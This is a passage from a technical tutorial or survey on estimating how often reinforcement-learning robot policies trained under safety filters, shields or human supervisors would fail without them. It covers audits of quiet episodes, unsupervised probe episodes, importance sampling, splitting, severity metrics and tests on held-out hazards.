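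Training under a supervisor tends to worsen the shortage of data, because a good supervisor keeps the learner away from the states that would show where the danger begins. *FAITH* (2026) keeps old unsafe and near-miss experiences in the filter's training data as the policy changes, which preserves data on dangers that some policy has already met. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* generates artificial situations in which robots are close to walls or to each other and moving closer, and queries the filter for an action in each. This can train a policy for situations it has never visited, but the policy also copies any mistake the filter makes there.

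### Wrong models, missing hazards and short look-ahead

A filter may have plenty of data and still use a wrong model of the robot's movement. Suppose it assumes a dry floor, where a robot driving at 2 metres per second can stop in 0.4 metres, and brakes when a box is 0.5 metres away. On a wet floor the robot needs 1 metre to stop, so it hits the box. The log records an intervention followed by a failure. This doesn't add to m, because a trigger came first, even though the supervisor no longer protects against this danger. In a count of interventions, the late braking counts the same as a successful rescue.

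*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) describes a shield that estimates changes in properties such as friction and mass. The paper warns that the shield can create false confidence where its data poorly cover extreme conditions. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar warning about shields for simulated diabetes treatment when a disturbance occurs that the model does not include.

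Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, train a filter entirely inside a learned model and make it avoid regions where the model is uncertain. Their method reduced failures during training by at least two orders of magnitude on two simulated tasks. As the robot collects data, the uncertain regions shrink and the filter becomes less restrictive, so the intervention rate can fall even if the policy stays the same. This is harmless if the model is accurate in the newly permitted regions, and Eisele and colleagues acknowledge that safety carries over to the real environment only to the extent that the model is accurate.

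A hazard can be missing from a shield's log because the designer left it out of the shield. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) tests a shield in a simulation where a robot must press the correct button and avoid moving obstacles. The shield can always stop the robot, but stopping doesn't help if the robot is touching a button that suddenly becomes the wrong one, so the researchers excluded buttons from the shield. The shielded robots hit no obstacles but still pressed wrong buttons, and none of those errors would appear in the shield's log. Penalizing wrong presses directly during training reduced them significantly.

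*AnySafe* (2025) lets the user specify at run time which outcomes the filter should prevent. This worked when training included diverse kinds of failure, but a filter trained on a restricted selection did not generalise to the rest. Even an adjustable filter therefore depends on which kinds of failure its designer thought to include in training.

A danger can also be too far ahead for the supervisor to detect. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of a robot near a vat of acid and a conveyor belt that leads to a second vat. A shield that checks two squares ahead keeps the robot out of the first vat but lets it step onto the belt, because the second vat is still out of range. By the time the second vat comes into range, the robot can no longer get off. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) points out that this can happen with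 any shield with limited look-ahead, even if the robot starts in a safe state.

*Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021) shows that how far ahead a supervisor must look depends on the hazard. Looking five steps ahead was enough for two trained agents to satisfy the simpler safety rules completely, without retraining. One rule in a bowling game would have required looking hundreds of frames ahead. The computation needed grows exponentially with the number of steps. With four possible actions, there are 1,024 sequences of five steps and about a million of ten.

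A shield can look further ahead by predicting with a learned model, or by using a critic to estimate what happens after the prediction ends, but it is then subject to the errors of the model or critic. *SAFTER* (Cinun, 2026) criticises barrier-function filters that check only whether the robot is safe now, and adds a check that it can still recover later. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) notes that failures in walking robots typically develop over several steps as the policy enters unfamiliar states. As with the 20-centimetre margin, a look-ahead that was adequate for a slow early policy may be too short for a faster one.

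### Tired and trusting operators

A human supervisor can recognise a hazard that nobody wrote down, but only while paying attention. In the Pong experiment, the supervisor needed 0.8 seconds per frame. At first, one frame in 166 involved a catastrophic action, or about one every two minutes. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, the rate fell to about one in 100,000, or one every 22 hours of watching at the same speed. A supervisor would probably become less attentive during such long gaps, and may also conclude that the agent no longer needs watching.

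Suppose a robot meets 100 dangers in its first set of episodes, and the operator catches 95. Later it meets 50 in the same number of episodes, but the operator has relaxed and catches only 30. Interventions have fallen by more than two-thirds and dangers by half, but missed dangers have risen from 5 to 20.

Supervisors also make mistakes when they supervise only briefly. After the first Road Runner Blocker failed, Saunders and colleagues checked the 20,000 frames used to train it and spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels. The Blocker trained on the corrected labels allowed 0.0001 deaths per frame instead of 0.002. Two of the researchers had done the original labelling themselves, so the mistakes were made by people who knew what to look for.

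### Interventions that move to another component

An intervention may disappear from the log because a different part of the system now makes it. Thumm and colleagues wanted to reduce the abrupt stops that a failsafe controller imposes on a robot, which make people nearby uncomfortable and strain the hardware. The usual method, penalizing the agent for each stop, worked badly in their button task. A penalty of 0.01 did not change how often the failsafe intervened. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent learned to avoid interventions above all else, and its performance fell drastically.

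They therefore added an earlier check. Each action of the policy lasts several time steps. At every step, the failsafe controller verifies that the robot could take one more step and still stop safely, and stops the robot if it could not. The new check runs once, before the action begins, and tests whether the robot could complete the whole action and then stop safely. If the test fails, the system either tries random replacement actions until one passes or moves the robot towards a safe point near the intended one. If it finds nothing suitable, it uses a neutral action such as standing still.

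In a simulation of a robot arm working near a person, the original system triggered the failsafe in up to 7.5 per cent of the policy's steps at the start of training and 2.5 per cent later. With the early check, the rate was about 0.25 per cent, and Thumm and colleagues report little or no loss of performance. This is a success for their purpose, since the robot moves more smoothly and the failsafe remains in place.

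The tenfold reduction is very weak evidence that the policy has become safer, because the early check is itself a supervisor. Suppose a frozen policy proposes 10,000 actions, 250 of which would trigger the failsafe. If the early check changes 225 of these and the failsafe handles the other 25, the failsafe count falls by 90 per cent, but the policy still needed correcting 250 times.

The total number of corrections may even rise. The early check considers every movement a nearby person could make during the whole action, but often the person would have moved away before the failsafe needed to act. Thumm and colleagues plot failsafe interventions but not the number of actions changed beforehand, so their results don't show whether the total rose or fell.

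To count corrections made by other components, engineers can record the policy's proposed action before any component modifies it, compare it with the action the robot executes, and count every safety-related difference. The log should also include help from outside the software. For example, if staff start clearing boxes out of the robot's way each morning, interventions will fall.

### Auditing episodes without interventions

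The simplest way to look for missed danger is to check episodes in which the supervisor did nothing. A failure ends an episode, so every missed failure lies in one of these quiet episodes, and

m = (1 − I) × (share of quiet episodes that end in failure).

Suppose the supervisor intervened in 50 of 1,000 episodes. An auditor reviews a random sample of 190 of the other 950 and finds 4 collisions. The estimate for m is 0.95 × 4/190, or 2 per cent, which is about 20 missed collisions in the 1,000 episodes. Because the auditor found only 4, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.5 to 5 per cent.

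An audit that finds no failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If n randomly chosen quiet episodes contain no failures, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate among all quiet episodes is about 3/n. For 190 episodes, that is 1.6 per cent. To lower the limit to 0.1 per cent, the auditor would have to review about 3,000 episodes and find no failures.

The sample must be random, or the auditor must know how the selection favoured some episodes over others. The audit must also use evidence from outside the supervisor, such as a contact sensor or a separate camera. Recording near misses also helps, since they are usually more common than collisions and show earlier where coverage is poor.

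Audits take longer when danger is rare. Saunders and colleagues needed 120 examples of catastrophic actions to train the Pong Blocker, and collecting them took about four hours with an untrained agent. They calculate that it would have taken 110 days with an agent that had already learned to avoid catastrophes. They suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early on, and calling in the supervisor only when the agent approaches an unfamiliar region. The second idea requires a detector that recognizes unfamiliar regions without error.

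### Comparing two detectors

A second detector can help to estimate how many dangerous events the supervisor missed, including some that neither detector found. Suppose that in one set of recordings the supervisor flags 20 dangerous events, an independent detector flags 30, and 10 events are on both lists. The second detector found 10 of the supervisor's 20, so it seems to find about half of all dangerous events. Its 30 would then be half the total:

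estimated total = 20 × 30 / 10 = 60.

The two lists contain 20 + 30 − 10 = 40 different events, so neither detector found the other 20 of the 60. The supervisor's coverage is at most a third (20 out of 60), and lower if some of its interventions came too late. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals caught in one round of trapping and counting how many turn up in the next.

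The calculation assumes that every flagged event was a real danger. If 5 of the supervisor's 20 were false alarms that the second detector did not flag, the estimate should be 15 × 30 / 10 = 45, with 10 unseen. The second detector must also use only the recording up to the intervention. If it uses the whole recording, it may miss dangers that the supervisor successfully averted, because the situation looks safe afterward. That would make the overlap too small and the estimate too high. Even without such errors, an overlap of 10 events is so small that the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 80.

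The most serious problem is that the detectors may share blind spots. Suppose there are another 40 dangerous events, all involving glass doors, and both detectors miss them because their laser sensors don't detect the glass. The true total is now 100, but the estimate is still 60 because the lists and their overlap have not changed. The estimate covers only the kinds of danger that each detector had some chance of finding.

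The estimate is also too low if the same events are merely hard for both detectors to find. If each detector finds 50 easy events with probability 0.8 and 50 hard ones with probability 0.1, each flags 45 events on average, and 32.5 of these appear on both lists. The estimated total is then about 62 events instead of 100. Almost all the overlap comes from easy events, so each detector appears to find 72 per cent of all events when it finds only 45 per cent.

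Saunders and colleagues cleaned their labels with a comparison of this kind, looking at frames where the Blocker disagreed with the person. This can reveal a momentary lapse, because the Blocker has learned from many similar frames that the person labelled correctly. It is much less likely to reveal a danger the person consistently overlooked, since the Blocker learned from the same labels. A contact sensor would be a better second detector for the room-crossing robot, because it registers a collision with glass as readily as one with cardboard.

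## Test episodes without the supervisor

An audit of quiet episodes can estimate m, and the supervisor's log gives I. Measuring h, the chance of failure after a trigger when nobody steps in, requires unsupervised runs. A probe episode evaluates a frozen policy without the supervisor's corrections.

### Setting up the probes

To test the room-crossing robot, the engineers first save a copy of the policy and switch learning off, so that every probe tests the same policy. The copy must also choose its actions as it will after deployment. Yang and colleagues, for example, use the average of the policy's action distribution at deployment, so probes of their policy should use the average too, rather than random samples.

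Next, the engineers draw layouts and start positions from the conditions in which the robot will work. They run each combination twice, once with the supervisor and once without. They randomize the order because, if all the supervised runs took place in the morning, a difference between the groups might be due to the light or the state of the battery.

Pairing the start states prevents one group from getting the easier layouts, and shows changes that an overall rate would hide. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a controller for a simulated four-legged robot on 119,920 matched episodes, chosen to include more risky terrain than usual. The new version succeeded in 681 episodes where the old one had failed, but failed in 335 where the old one had succeeded. The totals alone would have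 shown only a net gain of 346 successes. When comparing supervised and unsupervised runs, it is also worth examining pairs in which the robot fails only with the supervisor present, because the supervisor may be causing those failures.

The policy must not be able to tell which kind of run it is in. Leike and colleagues compare this to the diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test. For a robot, the cue could be as slight as the few milliseconds a filter adds to each step. The best remedy is to make both kinds of run look like deployment, for instance by having the operator watch from another room. Hiding the supervisor's absence only during the probes would not be enough, because the policy might still react to that absence once the supervisor is withdrawn, as the agent in *Parenting* occasionally did.

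Probe data must stay out of training, or the robot will practise on the test episodes. Choosing between policies by their probe results causes a similar problem. Suppose each of 50 saved policies fails in 1 per cent of episodes, and the engineers run 300 probes on each. On average, two or three will complete their probes without a failure, although they are no safer than the others. The chosen policy therefore needs a fresh set of probes.

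A detector that doesn't depend on the supervisor has to record failures, using rules that the engineers write beforehand. For example, He and colleagues count their four-legged robot as fallen if its body is less than 15 centimetres above the ground or tilts by more than 1.3 radians, about 75 degrees. They count a contact force above 80 newtons on the body or thigh as a collision. They also count getting stuck and running out of time as failures, and engineers would need to record these separately to measure F.

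The engineers repeat the probes at each stage of withdrawal. If the supervisor stops covering half the building while the robot keeps learning, the robot gathers different experience and its policy changes, so the earlier results no longer apply.

### What each kind of probe measures

| Kind of run | What happens at a trigger | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Full removal | Nobody steps in | F |
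| Shadow mode with a backstop | The supervisor records the trigger, and a last-resort mechanism acts only if harm is imminent | Where triggers would occur, and an upper limit on F |
| Standing aside at the first trigger | In some episodes, the supervisor does nothing from the first trigger onward | h |

When the supervisor is fully removed, the share of probes that end in failure directly estimates F. If the supervisor's software keeps recording, we can also use the same probes to see whether each failure followed a trigger, and so estimate I, h and m.

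In shadow mode, the supervisor records where it would intervene but does not act. The engineers can add a backstop, such as an emergency stop 5 centimetres from a box. The backstop is itself a supervisor with a smaller trigger set, so the earlier inequality applies to it. Suppose the normal supervisor would have intervened in 40 of 1,000 episodes, but the backstop has to act in only 6. Without either of them, the policy would fail in at most 0.6 per cent of episodes, plus any failures that the backstop missed. The ordinary log would give a limit of 4 per cent plus m. However, an emergency stop at 5 centimetres may come too late to prevent a collision, and the test has no other protection.

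Shadow mode also helps check for leftover cues. Supervised and unsupervised runs should be alike until the first trigger, so about the same share of each group should reach one. If 40 of 1,000 supervised runs reach a trigger but 75 of 1,000 unsupervised runs do, the gap is more than three standard errors, and something besides the corrections must differ between the groups. The total numbers of triggers aren't comparable, because an unsupervised robot may set off many more after the first.

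The supervisor can work normally until the first trigger and then, in a random tenth of cases, stand aside for the rest of the episode, which allows h to be estimated with fewer unsupervised runs. Suppose 10,000 episodes produce 200 first triggers, the supervisor stands aside after 20 of them, and 5 of those 20 episodes end in failure. The estimate of h is 25 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 9 to 49 per cent. Since I is 2 per cent, failures after a trigger contribute about 0.5 per cent to F, with a range of about 0.2 to 1 per cent. Removing the supervisor from the start would take about 1,000 unsupervised episodes to reach 20 triggers. The supervisor must stay out for the whole episode after standing aside, because returning at the second trigger would prevent some of the failures that h should include.

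### How many episodes are enough

A policy that fails in 1 per cent of episodes has about a 5 per cent chance (0.99^300) of completing 300 independent episodes without a failure. If 300 probes produce no failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on F is therefore about 1 per cent. The audit of quiet episodes uses the same 3/n rule. A single failure would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

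The episodes have to be independent. If the 300 probes are ten repetitions in each of 30 rooms, and the robot does almost the same thing every time it crosses a given room, they contain little more information than 30 probes. The upper limit would then be closer to 10 per cent.

When failures are common enough to count, the 95 per cent margin on an observed rate p in n episodes is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

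Yang and colleagues trained a policy with both the filter and the penalty. Without the filter, it succeeded in 92.7 per cent of 1,000 test environments. The margin of error is about 1.6 percentage points, which accounts for chance in the choice of environments but not for differences between training runs.

Small rates take many more episodes to estimate. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, give the number of episodes needed to estimate a rate F with relative error e as roughly (1 − F)/(F × e²). If F is 1 in 1,000 and the engineers want a standard error of 10 per cent of that value, they need about 100,000 episodes.

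### When failures are rare

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. After 300,000 training episodes, the typical policy fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would need about 330,000 random episodes, more than were used in training, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one fall. When the researchers compared 50 saved versions of the policy by random testing, 36 never failed, so the tests could not rank those 36.

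They therefore searched for failures. They trained a network to predict the probability of failure from the start state, drew many start states, and ran the policy only from the one with the highest predicted probability, repeating this until the policy failed. In the median case, the search found a fall after 33 episodes. For a simulated car, it needed 5 episodes to find a collision, compared with 1,000 for random testing. A simpler search, which repeats the start states that led to failures in training, found no failures for one of the humanoid policies. The policy may have learned to handle those start states but not others.

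A search can prove that failures exist, but its failure rate is not an estimate of F, because the tester chose difficult start states. Importance sampling corrects for that choice. The tester draws each start state x from a distribution q that favours danger, and weights the result by how much more or less common x is under the normal distribution p:

estimate of F = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) × (1 if episode i fails, otherwise 0), with w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

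Suppose the floor is wet in 1 per cent of the robot's normal episodes, and the engineers test it on a wet floor half the time. Each wet episode has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each dry episode 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If 50 of 500 wet episodes fail and none of 500 dry ones do, the estimate of F is 50 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.1 per cent. In 1,000 ordinary episodes, the engineers would expect only one such failure. But the method improves precision only for the dangers that the engineers knew to look for. The 500 dry episodes without a failure still leave an upper limit of 0.6 per cent on failures with a dry floor, which is six times the estimate of F.

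Uesato and colleagues used their failure predictor to choose q. They needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95 per cent confidence, compared with 510,000 under random testing. For the car, they needed 750 episodes, compared with 11,000 under random testing.

Uesato and colleagues trained their predictor on earlier, weaker versions of the policy, which failed more often. Their method assumes that the weaker versions fail in related ways, and they acknowledge that it is insufficient if they don't. Coverage drift can break this assumption. If the early robot bumps into boxes and the late one drives into glass doors, a predictor trained on the early failures will direct the tests to boxes. Supervised training also leaves few failures to learn from, and a predictor trained on interventions instead would reproduce the supervisor's blind spots.

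Importance sampling also requires q to give some probability to every start state from which the policy can fail. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses a defensive mixture, which keeps the weights below a fixed limit. If a tenth of the tests come from normal conditions, for example, no weight can exceed 10.

Even so, a few large weights can dominate the result. He and colleagues tested a physical robot arm in 50 episodes and calculated the effective sample size,

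(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

which was 12.44. As a rough guide, the uneven weights made the 50 episodes about as informative as 12 equally weighted ones.

A small focused test can even be worse at finding failures than a random one of the same size. Suppose the robot fails in 2 per cent of normal episodes, all in situations that the risk model rates as harmless, and each focused test has only a 1 per cent chance of being a normal episode. Fifty focused tests then have about a 1 per cent chance of finding a failure, compared with 64 per cent for 50 random ones. In the method used by He and colleagues, the same risk model selects training scenarios, switches between two policies and chooses test episodes, so a danger that the model misses may be scarce at every stage. They note that their confidence intervals do not allow for errors in the model.

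Splitting can also estimate a small F, by treating it as a product of larger probabilities. Suppose a tenth of the robot's episodes come within 50 centimetres of a box, a tenth of those within 20, a tenth of those within 5, and a tenth of those end in a collision. The failure rate is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, but a few hundred simulated runs can estimate each of the four probabilities. Whenever a run reaches the next distance, the simulator copies it and continues each copy with different random events. The probe in which the supervisor stands aside uses the same idea with one intermediate level, the first trigger.

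Norden and colleagues applied a form of splitting to OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system. They scored each simulated drive by how close it came to danger, discarded the safest drives, replaced them with copies of the others and varied the copies at random. By repeating this, they estimated one failure per 1,250 miles, using about a hundredth of the simulations that standard methods would need.

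This method requires a continuous safety score, such as the smallest distance to another car. Uesato and colleagues recorded only whether the policy failed, so they had nothing to rank. The score must also fall as real danger approaches, so a score based on a sensor that cannot detect glass would not lead the search towards the glass door. Norden and colleagues add that the number of samples and the range explored by the random changes limit the kinds of failure the method finds. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) notes that the method's efficiency depends strongly on where the tester puts the levels.

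### Long and severe violations

F counts a light touch and a crash at full speed as one failure each. Some violations, such as driving too fast or crossing an area reserved for people, do not end the episode. The usual measure for these is the average cost per episode, where each unsafe step has a cost of 1.

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that an average treats a few severe violations like many mild ones. They propose the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC) instead. For each episode, they divide the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps by the episode's length. They then take the highest value in each batch of episodes and average these values over the batches.

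Suppose two episodes of 50 steps each contain nine unsafe steps, so both have a cost of 9. In one, the robot spends eight consecutive steps in a forbidden area and returns later for one more, so the value is 8/50 = 0.16. In the other, it enters the area three times for three steps each, so the value is 3/50 = 0.06.

Eckel and colleagues designed EMCC for use during training, when a policy that ends up fairly safe may have had long violations earlier. In one of their environments, the SAC-Lag algorithm finished with an average cost of 3.3 per episode, against 9.4 for TRPO-Lag. But SAC-Lag's EMCC, calculated from the worst tenth of batches, was higher throughout training, at 0.63 against 0.22 in the middle third.

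The same calculation works for probes with a frozen policy, but EMCC measures only duration. Eight steps just inside the forbidden area count the same as eight steps through the middle of a crowd. If a collision ends the episode, the longest run is always a single step, and the result depends only on how early the robot crashed. Impact speed is more useful in that case. A 50-kilogram robot that touches ten boxes at 0.1 metres per second has 0.25 joules of kinetic energy each time, while one that collides once at 2 metres per second has 100 joules.

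Another option is conditional value at risk, the average over a chosen fraction of the worst episodes. Suppose one policy takes a single unsafe step in each of 1,000 episodes, and another takes 100 unsafe steps in each of 10 episodes and none in the other 990. Both average one unsafe step per episode, but over the worst 1 per cent of episodes the averages are 1 and 100. With only 300 probes, the worst 1 per cent is three episodes, so the estimate can be very uncertain.

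### Probing where failures cause real harm

Running the robot unsupervised to see how often it fails may be unacceptable if a failure can injure someone. Rare-event methods find failures faster but don't make them less harmful, so the objection still applies.

Engineers can use the supervised record to calculate an upper limit on the risk before testing. The expected number of failures in n probes is n × F, which is at most n × (I + m). For a policy with I at 0.2 per cent and m at 0.1 per cent, 300 probes should produce at most 0.9 failures on average. For an early policy with I at 40 per cent, the limit is 120, so the engineers should wait. They can also stop at the first failure, so that people are exposed to at most one, and 300 probes without a failure still give an upper limit of 1 per cent on F.

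Norden and colleagues argue that testing must begin in simulation or on closed courses. In simulation, the engineers can remove the supervisor freely, but the result depends on the simulator's accuracy. They can partly check that accuracy by running the same policy under supervision in simulation and on the real robot. If the simulated robot reaches a trigger in 2 per cent of episodes and the real one in 6 per cent, the simulated F is not trustworthy. Agreement would support the simulated values of I and m but not of h, because a simulator could reproduce normal driving well and still be wrong about how the robot skids when it brakes hard.

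The engineers can also run real tests in which failures are reversible. They could replace the boxes with foam blocks of the same size and colour, or fly a drone above a net. The blocks must produce the same sensor readings as the boxes, or the policy may behave differently around them. Because the policy is frozen, it can't learn from these tests that collisions are harmless.

Slower tests are safer but can make the policy look much better than it is. With the dry-floor brakes from the earlier example, the robot needs 0.4 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, but only 0.1 metres from 1 metre per second. If it starts braking 0.2 metres from a box, it stops in time at the lower speed and hits the box at the higher one. The slow test would give an h of 0, although h at full speed is 1. A policy that fails slow tests is probably not ready for faster ones, but a policy that passes needs further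 probes as the engineers raise the speed.

### Evaluation under a protective intervention

Turchetta and colleagues faced the same objection when they designed their curriculum, because the teacher has to evaluate students whose policies may not be safe yet. They propose that the teacher measure the student's reward under a special intervention, i₀, whose triggers surround the unsafe set so that the student cannot reach it. If the student breaks a constraint, such as the cap on trigger visits, the teacher instead receives a reward of −2 × T × R, where T is the length of the episode and R is the largest reward in the environment.

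This makes the evaluation safe, but it also lets the supervisor affect the measurement. Turchetta and colleagues say that evaluation under i₀ underestimates quality, since i₀ adds constraints to the original problem. Their inequality compares the best possible policies under i₀ and in the original environment, so a particular student can still look better under i₀ than it would alone. Suppose a student on the ice grid heads for a hole in half its episodes, and each time a soft reset moves it back one square and it then finds the goal. It succeeds in every supervised episode but would fail in about half of them without the supervisor. Unless the cap on trigger visits is strict enough, the large penalty won't prevent the teacher from rewarding this student.

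For estimating safety, the useful result of such an evaluation is I, which is an upper limit on F because the triggers of i₀ surround the unsafe set. The evaluation gives no information about h. Smaller trigger sets give tighter limits, as with the backstop in shadow mode, if they still surround the unsafe set.

In their experiments, Turchetta and colleagues scored the finished students in the original environment rather than with i₀, since simulated crashes did no damage. Engineers with a physical robot could similarly use a protective intervention while the policy is still changing, and run unsupervised tests only on a frozen policy that they are considering for deployment.

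## Tests on hazards held out of training

A policy can pass every unsupervised probe without having learned to respond to the danger itself. The red-floor policy from the grid example follows the same route with or without a supervisor, so its unsupervised failure rate F is zero as long as the floor around the lava stays red. More probes in that room would tighten the confidence limit on F there, but they could not distinguish a policy that avoids lava from one that has memorised where the supervisor used to intervene. To tell them apart, the engineers need held-out hazards, which are dangers, layouts or disturbances that they keep out of all supervised training and use only for testing.

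In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) found that agents could fail dangerously in unseen environments even when they performed perfectly in the training ones. In a gridworld, simple changes such as averaging several networks and adding a classifier that blocks actions greatly reduced these catastrophes. Similar methods did not significantly reduce them in CoinRun, a harder game. However, disagreement between the networks helped predict whether a catastrophe was a few steps away, so an agent could use it to decide when to ask a person for help.

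### What to hold out

| What changes | Example for the room-crossing robot | What the test isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of known hazards | Boxes stand where no training layout had them | Memorised routes and locations |
| Usual markers of known hazards | Engineers take away the red tape around the boxes | Whether the policy responds to the hazard or to its marker |
| Type of hazard | A glass door or an open stairwell | Whether avoidance extends beyond the hazards in training |
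| Dynamics or sensor noise | A wet floor, a heavier load or noisier distance readings | Whether the policy's margins still suffice when the robot moves or senses differently |
| Starting state | The robot starts 15 centimetres from a box, inside the former trigger set | Recovery, which supervised training gives the policy little chance to practise |

Some new hazard positions differ more from the training positions than others. If the training layouts had a box 1 metre or 3 metres from the door, the policy only has to interpolate for a box at 2 metres, but it has to extrapolate for one at 6 metres. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests these cases separately. It trains agents on layouts with obstacles and goals near the centre and tests them on structurally different layouts. For simulated running robots, it instead holds out some target speeds from within the training range,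 which it describes as the more straightforward test.

The engineers can also reverse the marker test by putting red tape where there is no box and seeing whether the robot makes a detour. Nobody can get hurt, so they can try this early on the real robot. A detour shows that the policy responds to tape, but the policy may also respond to boxes, so the engineers still need the test with boxes and no tape.

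*Capability-Conditioned Graph Control Barrier Functions for Zero-Shot Safe Navigation* (2026) tests a policy under changed dynamics. The policy is trained for teams of robots that can steer by up to 40 degrees, then tested with limits of 30 and 50 degrees. Across all team sizes and obstacle densities, success changed by at most 2.9 per cent and safety by at most 1.5 per cent. A harder test in the same paper holds out a whole type of robot, whose steering ability depends strongly on its speed. Yang and colleagues trained their policies with the disturbances used in their second navigation test, so those disturbances were not held out.

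*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* gives the lack of near-collisions in the training data as one reason why policies trained with a filter fail without it. This is why recovery starts are worth testing. A policy trained behind the filter with SAC, a standard actor-critic algorithm, collided in 98 per cent of episodes when the filter was removed. The failure rate from recovery starts is related to h but can differ from it, because engineers choose the recovery starts, whereas h depends on the trigger states that the policy reaches by itself, which may be easier or harder.

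A test is easier to interpret if it changes one thing at a time. If a robot crashes in a new room with different lighting, a wet floor and a glass door, the engineers can't tell from the crash alone which of these caused it.

### The two-by-two design

The same frozen policy can be tested under four conditions, with the supervisor present or absent and the hazard familiar or held out. The collision rates below are invented. The last column gives the share of supervised episodes with familiar hazards in which the robot reaches the door.

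| Pattern | Familiar, supervised | Familiar, unsupervised | Held out, supervised | Held out, unsupervised | Arrivals (familiar, supervised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internalised safety | 1% | 2% | 2% | 4% | 96% |
| Dependence on the supervisor | 1% | 30% | 2% | 34% | 95% |
| Memorised triggers | 1% | 2% | 3% | 38% | 96% |
| General lack of skill | 6% | 33% | 8% | 36% | 41% |

A dependent policy fails as soon as the supervisor is absent, even in familiar rooms, and new hazards make little further difference. For a policy that has memorised triggers, removing the supervisor in familiar rooms raises the collision rate by only 1 percentage point, and introducing new hazards under supervision raises it by only 2. The rate reaches 38 per cent only when both change at once, so testing each change separately would not have revealed the problem.

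The unskilled policy has about the same collision rates as the dependent one, but it rarely reaches the door even with the supervisor's help. This difference can disappear if the supervisor is good enough to steer a poor policy to its goal. The engineers then need a comparison policy trained without the supervisor, as in the earlier drone and navigation experiments. Real policies can also combine these faults, and then the table only suggests which one is larger.

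The supervised test with held-out hazards is worth running first, because the engineers would see a high intervention rate in the log before anyone had to drive without protection. As in the drone experiment, the gap between supervised and unsupervised results gives a minimum intervention rate. In the row for memorised triggers, the gap is 38 − 3 = 35 percentage points, so the supervisor must have intervened in at least 35 per cent of the supervised episodes with new hazards. If interventions and missed failures are both rare with the new hazards, the unsupervised failure rate for those hazards must also be low, because F ≤ I + m.

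This works as an early warning only if the supervisor detects the new hazard. If its sensor cannot detect glass, the collision rate with a glass door might be 37 per cent with the supervisor and 38 per cent without it, and the log would contain few interventions.

### Baselines and fair hazards

A low failure rate on a held-out hazard may only mean that the hazard was easy to avoid. To check, the engineers can run the same tests on a baseline policy that learned to reach the door without a supervisor or any penalty for collisions. If the baseline hits the new hazard in 40 per cent of episodes and the supervised policy hits it in 4 per cent, the safety training probably carried over to the new hazard. If the baseline hits it in only 5 per cent, the supervised policy's 4 per cent is very weak evidence that the training carried over, because the hazard is seldom in the way.

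*Beyond Imitation* (2026) takes a navigation policy that learned by imitation, trains it further with reinforcement learning, and tests it on 1,010 tasks in scenes crowded with cylinders and cubes instead of furniture. The policy succeeded on 90.1 per cent of the tasks, and the paper presents this as a sign that obstacle avoidance was not strictly tied to particular objects. But the policy had already succeeded on 88.1 per cent before the extra training. If the tasks are treated as independent, the margin of error on that difference is about 2.7 percentage points, so the gain could be chance. The policy did avoid unfamiliar shapes, but most of that ability came from its earlier training.

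*LIBERO-Safety* (2026) is a benchmark for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. Its baselines do badly enough to make the test informative. Models with no training for the tasks almost never succeeded and often collided. Training them on demonstrations without obstacles made them better at the tasks but left collision rates high.

A policy also has a fair chance to avoid a hazard only if its sensors can detect it. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) uses a vision-language model to warn a driving agent of trouble ahead. On wide roads with sparse traffic, the front camera rarely showed a collision coming until impact, so the model had little to base a warning on. Thin objects cause similar problems. The humanoid robot in *Learning Safe Humanoid Navigation from Reduced Order Models* (Compton, Olkin and colleagues, 2026) receives its laser scans as an image with pixels 1 degree wide.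 At 3 metres, one pixel covers about 5 centimetres, so a narrow pole may affect only one column of the image.

The robot must also be physically able to avoid the hazard. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* points out that when a robot is already coasting towards an obstacle, there may be no acceleration that meets the filter's safety conditions. A recovery test that starts in that state might measure only the limits of the motors. On a real robot, a skilled operator can attempt the recovery from the same state, using only the policy's sensor data and controls. If the operator can't avoid a collision either, the test is probably unfair.

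In small simulated worlds, software can calculate the lowest probability of disaster that any behaviour could achieve after each action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents MiniGridSafe, a set of grid environments with automatically generated mathematical models that make this calculation possible. If even the best behaviour has a 10 per cent chance of sliding into lava, a policy that fails in 10 per cent of episodes has done as well as possible.

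Failures on an unfair hazard still count towards F if the robot will encounter that hazard in deployment. A robot that cannot detect glass is unsafe near glass doors, but it needs a better sensor rather than more training.

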